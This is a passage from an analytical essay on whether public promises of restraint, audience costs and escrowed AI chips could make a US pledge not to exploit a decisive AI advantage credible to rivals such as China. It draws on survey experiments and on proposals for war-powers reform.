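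Voters' fear of AI could restrain a president more than their dislike of inconsistency. Polls show most Americans want AI development to slow down, which is why the safety promise did so much better in the calculation. A reassurance promise could benefit from the same fear if it covered a system voters thought was dangerous. For example, a promise not to let AI launch cyberattacks without human approval would offer China some protection, and Americans might worry that an AI able to do so would start a war by mistake. They would probably worry less about a reliable system for finding Chinese submarines.

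Patell and Guest stress that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If so, a promise may need to reduce the rival's fear only enough to prevent an attack.

In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being dominated. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that an American president would exploit it. The chance of being dominated is then 25%, so the rival attacks. If a public promise lowers the chance of exploitation to 35%, the chance of being dominated falls to 17.5% and the rival holds back. The penalty would only have to deter enough possible presidents to bring the risk below 20%.

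This peace would be fragile. If AI progress raised the chance of a decisive advantage from 50% to 60%, the risk would rise to 21% and the rival would attack, even though the president's promise and voters' willingness to enforce it had not changed.

### Whether a rival would expect voters to punish

A promise will not calm a rival that expects voters to forgive the president for breaking it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people expect an adversary's citizens to punish an empty threat. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,404 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2035. A foreign leader either threatened to remove an American military base from a neighbouring country by force or made no threat. In both versions, the United States kept the base and the leader did nothing. Respondents then said whether they thought the leader's people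 would approve.

Foreigners expected approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat, more than twice the 12-point drop that Tomz measured when an American president abandoned a verbal threat. The stories differed, but the comparison suggests that foreigners might overestimate how much voters care about consistency. If so, a promise could reassure a rival even when voters would not enforce it, at least until a leader broke one and escaped punishment.

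Respondents expected about the same drop in a democracy (27.1 points) as in a dictatorship (30.0 points). Takei and colleagues conclude that leaders of both kinds can tie their hands. But the question was about disapproval, and a dictator can survive a good deal of it. A government deciding whether to rely on a promise would also want to know whether disapproval could harm the leader who broke it.

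The experiment also found that a threat made people more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Expected punishment for bluffing may have contributed, but the threat also revealed that the leader was considering an attack, which would worry people even if they thought nobody would punish a bluff.

A rival might judge a promise of restraint differently. People can easily imagine citizens being annoyed when their leader looks weak to a foreign power. But to rely on an American reassurance promise, Chinese officials would have to believe that Americans would punish their president for gaining an advantage over China. Takei and colleagues did not ask about anything like this.

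Power makes the problem worse. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about a future dispute in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China threatened to pressure American forces if the United States refused, and offered peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

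Chinese military superiority raised belief in China's threat by 0.40 on a five-point scale, but lowered belief in its assurance that it would leave American forces alone if it got the islands. That drop was 0.18. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by 0.34 without making the threat less believable. A good reputation can therefore more than offset the distrust created by some additional power, and a state need not look weak to earn that reputation. But military superiority around a group of islands is a very small advantage compared with one that would make retaliation impossible.

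Cebul and colleagues suggest two reasons why a record of restraint might help. A state with a good reputation has something to lose by breaking its word, and its past behaviour may also show that its aims are limited. Only the first reason involves a penalty. In their experiment, China both went back on a deal and acted more aggressively when it pressed Vietnam for more, so the results can't separate the two reasons.

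The survey of Americans about military buildups in China and Japan came closer to isolating the effect of the broken commitment, and it suggests that a state risks losing foreign trust when it breaks its word. But it did not test whether this risk makes a promise more believable beforehand.

All three surveys asked ordinary Americans, but the leaders of China or Russia would decide whether to start a preventive war. Takei and colleagues defend surveying ordinary Americans partly by citing a study in which Israeli members of parliament judged other countries' resolve much as the American public did. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that elites tend to be more patient and better at seeing an opponent's point of view. Elites might therefore think harder about whether a promise would survive a change in power. Takei and colleagues also cite research which found that experienced leaders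 rely more on what they already believe than on an adversary's signals.

Some evidence comes from real governments. *Lame Ducks and Coercive Diplomacy* (Haynes 2012) compared disputes started by presidents who could run again with those started by presidents who could not. In theory, threats are less believable when voters can no longer punish the president. How often targets resisted and how hostile the crises became fit this theory, but the outcomes of the crises did not differ. Foreign governments may therefore pay some attention to another country's elections, though Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments facing democratic threats did not reason about voters as the theory requires.

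A rival that does pay attention would trust a promise less as the president's final term approached, and might see the last years before that term as its best chance to attack.

### Making the promise more costly to break

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, partly to raise the domestic penalty for breaking a promise. A president who had to consult Congress before attacking another country would face objections before acting, and would look worse for ignoring them. The current rules leave a lot of room for evasion. Earlier administrations argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 did not legally count as hostilities or war. A 2014 bill to reform war powers would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack using AI, which could involve no soldiers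 and end within hours.

Covert action is even harder for voters to punish. The president can limit some reports on it to eight leaders of Congress and keep other members uninformed for long periods. Patell and Guest propose closing these gaps, and ending the Secretary of Defense's power to restrict reports on the most secret weapons programmes when the weapons come from AI. These changes would make it more likely that somebody objected in time, but they would not make members of Congress object if they wanted the advantage as much as the president did.

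A state could instead risk something valuable that it would lose whether or not voters were angry. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls a cost reducible if the sender incurs it in advance and can later offset it by following through. He compared reducible costs with tied hands and two other kinds of signal in experiments on 1,707 Americans. Respondents read that a country had threatened war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of the signal was 0, 2 or 10.

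| Type of signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when the cost was low, but people found the low-cost version no more believable than low-cost tied hands. Reducible costs improved more because they started from a much lower rating. The two signals should have been equivalent when the cost was zero, so the gap between 4.45 for tied hands and 3.11 for reducible costs probably reflects how Quek described them. The experiments tested threats of war, so a promise of restraint might produce different results.

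Patell and Guest's version for AI is an escrow, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Like an audience cost, the assets must be worth at least as much as the gain from domination. The government could in principle keep adding assets until they were worth enough, but it cannot choose how angry voters will be.

The government would need to get the assets back eventually, or it would have little reason to hand them over. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely while it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the third party could return the assets several years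 after the United States reached some level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

It is hard to know how large a deposit would be enough. Assets that seem valuable today might be worth little to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. A dominant state might also take its property back by force. The third party could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as an attack began, so that the United States would have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same time.

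An escrow could also give voters a reason of their own to object. Americans who did not mind deceiving China might still be angry with a president who had lost a large share of the country's computing power. Their anger would be much weaker if the country no longer needed the chips.
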